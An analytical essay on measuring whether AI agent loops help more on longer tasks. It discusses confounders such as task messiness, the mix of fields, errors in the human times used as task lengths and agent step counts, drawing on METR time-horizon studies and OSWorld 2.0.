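In METR's suite, longer tasks tend to be messier, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores. This imbalance is enough to reverse a trend in loop gains. Suppose a suite has 100 short tasks, 10 of them messy, and 100 long tasks, 80 of them messy. The table shows two invented sets of loop gains for this suite, in percentage points.

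| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **If mess demands a loop** | | |
| Gain on tidy tasks | 10 | 5 |
| Gain on messy tasks | 40 | 35 |
| Gain on all tasks | 13 | 29 |
| **If mess defeats a loop** | | |
| Gain on tidy tasks | 20 | 30 |
| Gain on messy tasks | 0 | 5 |
| Gain on all tasks | 18 | 10 |

In the upper half, the overall gain more than doubles from short tasks to long ones, even though it falls with length among both tidy and messy tasks. In the lower half, the gain rises with length in both groups but falls overall. A researcher who knew only the tasks' lengths would get the direction of the effect wrong in both cases.

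The interaction test can allow for this by adding two terms, e·m + f·L·m, where m is the messiness score and L is 1 with the loop and 0 without it. The coefficient f then measures how much each point of messiness changes the gain, and d again measures the effect of length. Separating the two effects requires short messy tasks and long tidy ones, but METR's suite has few short messy tasks.

Messy tasks plausibly require a loop. In one METR task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface, with its documentation in a nearby file. Even successful agents typically guessed the commands first and read the documentation only after an error, so a single call would have submitted the wrong guess.

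Other kinds of mess remove the feedback that a loop relies on. Two of the hardest METR tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while using queries sparingly. Without an easy way to check, models often couldn't tell whether their solutions were right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is also harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America. If developers train agents mainly on tasks with automatic checks, loop gain may grow fastest on tidy work.

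### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

Real work also has requirements that automatic scoring misses. In METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, in a ReAct loop. It could not see the tests the maintainers had written.

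The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 runs by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none produced code the project could merge without substantial extra work. Of the four passing runs, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three broke rules on formatting or data types.

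None of the 15 were fit to merge, but with so few cases the true rate could still be as high as about 18%. Given these success rates, the loop can have raised success on the 18 issues by at most about 38 percentage points if success means passing the tests, and about 18 if it means being fit to merge. If longer tasks have more unstated requirements, scoring by tests alone would overstate the gain most on the longest ones.

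An agent loop can easily repair some of these faults, because a formatting checker returns an error message just as a failing program does. METR did little to optimise the agent, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A newer model or more specific instructions could produce much better results.

An agent's work can be useful even when its merge rate is zero. METR roughly estimates that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make the code mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. Both are well below the maintainers' average of 1.3 hours. A loop could therefore save time on long tasks without raising the share that it finishes.

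### Mixing questions with coding

Loops may also help more in some fields than in others. Suppose a loop raises a model's success rate from 60% to 65% on factual questions and from 30% to 65% on coding tasks, regardless of task length. Now suppose a test suite's short tasks are 90% questions and 10% coding, while its long tasks are 10% questions and 90% coding.

| | Questions | Coding | All short tasks | All long tasks |
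|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without loop | 60% | 30% | 57% | 33% |
| Success with loop | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Gain in points | 5 | 35 | 8 | 32 |
| Log-odds gain | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The gain is four times as large on the long tasks, even though length has no effect within either field. Measuring the gain in log-odds can correct for a ceiling effect, but doesn't remove this trend. A regression that lets the gain differ by field removes the trend if each field has both short and long tasks.

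Combining published results can lead to the same mistake. The best loop added less than 4 points to GPT-4's score on HumanEval, while a loop added almost 20 to Claude Opus 4's on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench bugs probably take people longer than the HumanEval problems, but they also depend on code that isn't in the prompt, and the two results use different models.

A similar mixture appears in real data. Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, sorted planning tasks by how many parts or constraints each had. Success did not change steadily with that number, which they attribute to the changing proportions of shopping and travel tasks.

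A few unusual long tasks can also change a horizon estimate substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its suite, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, because the model had scored highly on the long research-engineering tasks among them.

### Horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, competition maths and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more. On tasks that involve operating a desktop or website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

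Differences this large could move the peak in percentage-point gain from hours to minutes, because the peak lies between the model's horizons with and without the loop. If the gain peaked on two-hour tasks in software, an equivalent improvement in computer use would peak on tasks of one to three minutes. Averaging the two fields could then produce almost any trend, depending on the suite's mix of the two at each task length.

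The strength of the link between length and difficulty also varied. It was strong on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, though METR suspects that the harder problems are harder in ways other than being longer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions, the link was noisy. It appeared strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Mertens and colleagues also found a weak link in their text-based work tasks.

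The cross-domain horizons are rough. Many human times are estimates, and for benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed that success falls with task length as it does in METR's own suite. One of these was OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, so its estimated horizon is not evidence that length matters for computer use. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI publication, adds that these benchmarks have the same problems with realism as METR's suite and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. For these reasons, agreement between the benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it appears.

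### Short tasks that agents find hard

Tasks in the original OSWorld take people about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 solves 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version. A single call can't look at the screen or click, so it would presumably solve almost none. The loop gain on these two-minute tasks would then be about 80 points, which contradicts the strong form of the claim. A defender could reply that the strong form was meant only for tasks that a single call can attempt.

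*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 much longer tasks, with a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim, which involves reading a policy, matching receipts to bank records and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. The best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks.

Here, the loop gain in percentage points probably shrinks with length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. If a single call would have failed every task, these success rates equal the loop gains. The decline is partly a floor effect.

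Short tasks were often hard too. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points, and easy if they averaged more than 70%.

| Human time | Hard for agents | Easy for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% | not stated |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% | not stated |

The percentages are consistent with there being only nine tasks under 30 minutes, one of them easy for agents and four hard, so the first row is very uncertain.

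The agent fails one booking task because an advertisement keeps moving across the screen. A person can close it easily. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. The task requires feedback, but each turn of the loop is too slow for the feedback to be useful. The researchers conclude that the link between human time and success in METR's software tasks holds only partly for computer use.

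### Errors in the human times

When a study runs both configurations on the same tasks, errors in the human times can only distort how the loop gain appears to change with task length, not create a gain where there is none. The distortion depends on the type of error.

If every recorded time is wrong by the same factor, the slope on a logarithmic scale stays the same, but the boundary between "short" and "long" moves. The shift can be large. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from one of METR's own code projects, the project's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes each, while contractors needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes.

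If a loop helped on these issues, the gain would count as one on short tasks by the maintainers' times and on long tasks by the contractors' times. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better, which makes sense because neither a contractor nor a model starts out knowing the project. A claim that loops start to help at "about an hour" therefore needs to specify whose completion times it is based on.

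Results on these issues differed widely even when the human time was the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a perfect score on one of the three five-minute issues and zero on another, which only required simple comments in ten files.

Random errors in the human times flatten the measured trend. If V is the variance of the true task lengths on a logarithmic scale and E is the variance of the errors, the measured slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by V/(V + E). ErnestScribbler calculates that an error as large as the typical spread between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If only one person has timed each task, E is therefore about 1.2 squared, or 1.4.

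For tasks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours, V is about 8.2, and the measured slope is about 85% of the true one. For tasks between 5 minutes and an hour, V is about 1.1, and the measured slope is about 43% of the true one. With four independent timings per task, that 43% would rise to about 75%. Timing errors alone could therefore make a study with a narrow range of task lengths underestimate a real trend by more than half.

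Some errors also depend on the length of the task. Reading overhead takes 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, so two tasks with the same label could differ threefold in actual work, as much as the 5-minute and 15-minute labels differ. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port, which a model may already know.

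METR counts only successful attempts when estimating human times. This matters most for long tasks, many of which had fewer than half of their attempts succeed. In its July 2025 comparison, METR instead divided OSWorld's times by the human success rate of 72%, which makes them 38% longer. If tasks labelled eight hours really take 16, while five-minute labels are correct, the true range is 7.6 doublings instead of 6.6, and a rise in loop gain would look about 15% steeper per doubling than it is.

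ErnestScribbler found that such errors hardly affect METR's best-known result, the rate at which horizons grow. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the uncertainty in individual horizons grew by 14%. This supports the trend over time, because every model faces the same tasks and any wrong labels affect all of them. Wrong labels could distort a trend in loop gain more, because it compares short tasks with different, longer ones. ErnestScribbler also could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short.

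The share of estimated task lengths has risen as the suite has grown. It was 12% in the 2025 study, and Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated 29% of the times in the later suite of 228 tasks.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of those 228 tasks is for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. The curve is close to a straight line except for the flat stretch. Because of that stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR had written in January 2026 that a flexible curve would be better than its standard formula, but it preferred a method that was easy to understand.

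Comparing length bands inside the flat stretch is therefore a poor test of whether loops help more on longer tasks. Between 3-minute and 25-minute tasks, human time doubles about three times but difficulty hardly changes. If the gain from loops depends on difficulty, it would barely change between those two bands but could shift quickly beyond half an hour. This might partly explain why loops seem to matter for tasks that take hours and not for those that take minutes. The average times at GAIA's three levels, from 6.8 to 17.7 minutes, all fall in the flat stretch, although the curve describes METR's software tasks and may not apply to web research.

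Reading overhead could be one cause of the flat stretch, since it makes the time labels on short tasks unreliable. Loops might also help more as tasks get longer over this range. The AI systems used agent loops on tasks longer than a minute, so the curve shows how difficult those tasks are with a loop. If single calls did steadily worse from 2 to 30 minutes while agents did equally well throughout, the gain from loops would grow even though the curve is flat. Running METR's short tasks without a loop would distinguish the two explanations.

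Even outside the flat stretch, tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. A handful of long tasks in a study of loop gain may therefore not represent others of the same length.

### Why the agent's steps can't replace human time

The number of steps an agent takes is a flawed substitute for human task times when nobody has measured them, because failures add steps and so the number depends on whether the agent succeeds. Wang, Peng and Wang ran DeepSeek-v4-flash in a ReAct loop on BrowseComp-Plus. It succeeded in 279 of the 287 runs that ended within 20 actions (97.2%), but in only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100 actions (14.1%). On SWE-bench Lite, the success rate fell from 84.8% to 34.7% between the same two ranges.

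Sorting tasks this way can create a strong trend even if all the tasks take people equally long. For example, if a single call solved half of the BrowseComp-Plus tasks in both groups, the loop gain would be +47 points on the "short" tasks and −36 on the "long" ones. A single call has no steps to count, so a study would have to sort tasks by the loop's runs, which already reflect the outcome the study is trying to explain.

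The step count also depends on the software. On the same *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks, with the same human times, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it could make only one tool call per step and 161 when it could make several.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by counting the steps in a task's design before any agent attempts it, as AgentSynth does, but this count doesn't measure how long a person would take. Other substitutes for human time also have problems. METR found that o1's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs, had no significant relationship with the job's price. On a set of questions about videos, GPT-4o mini did about equally well however long the relevant parts of the video were.
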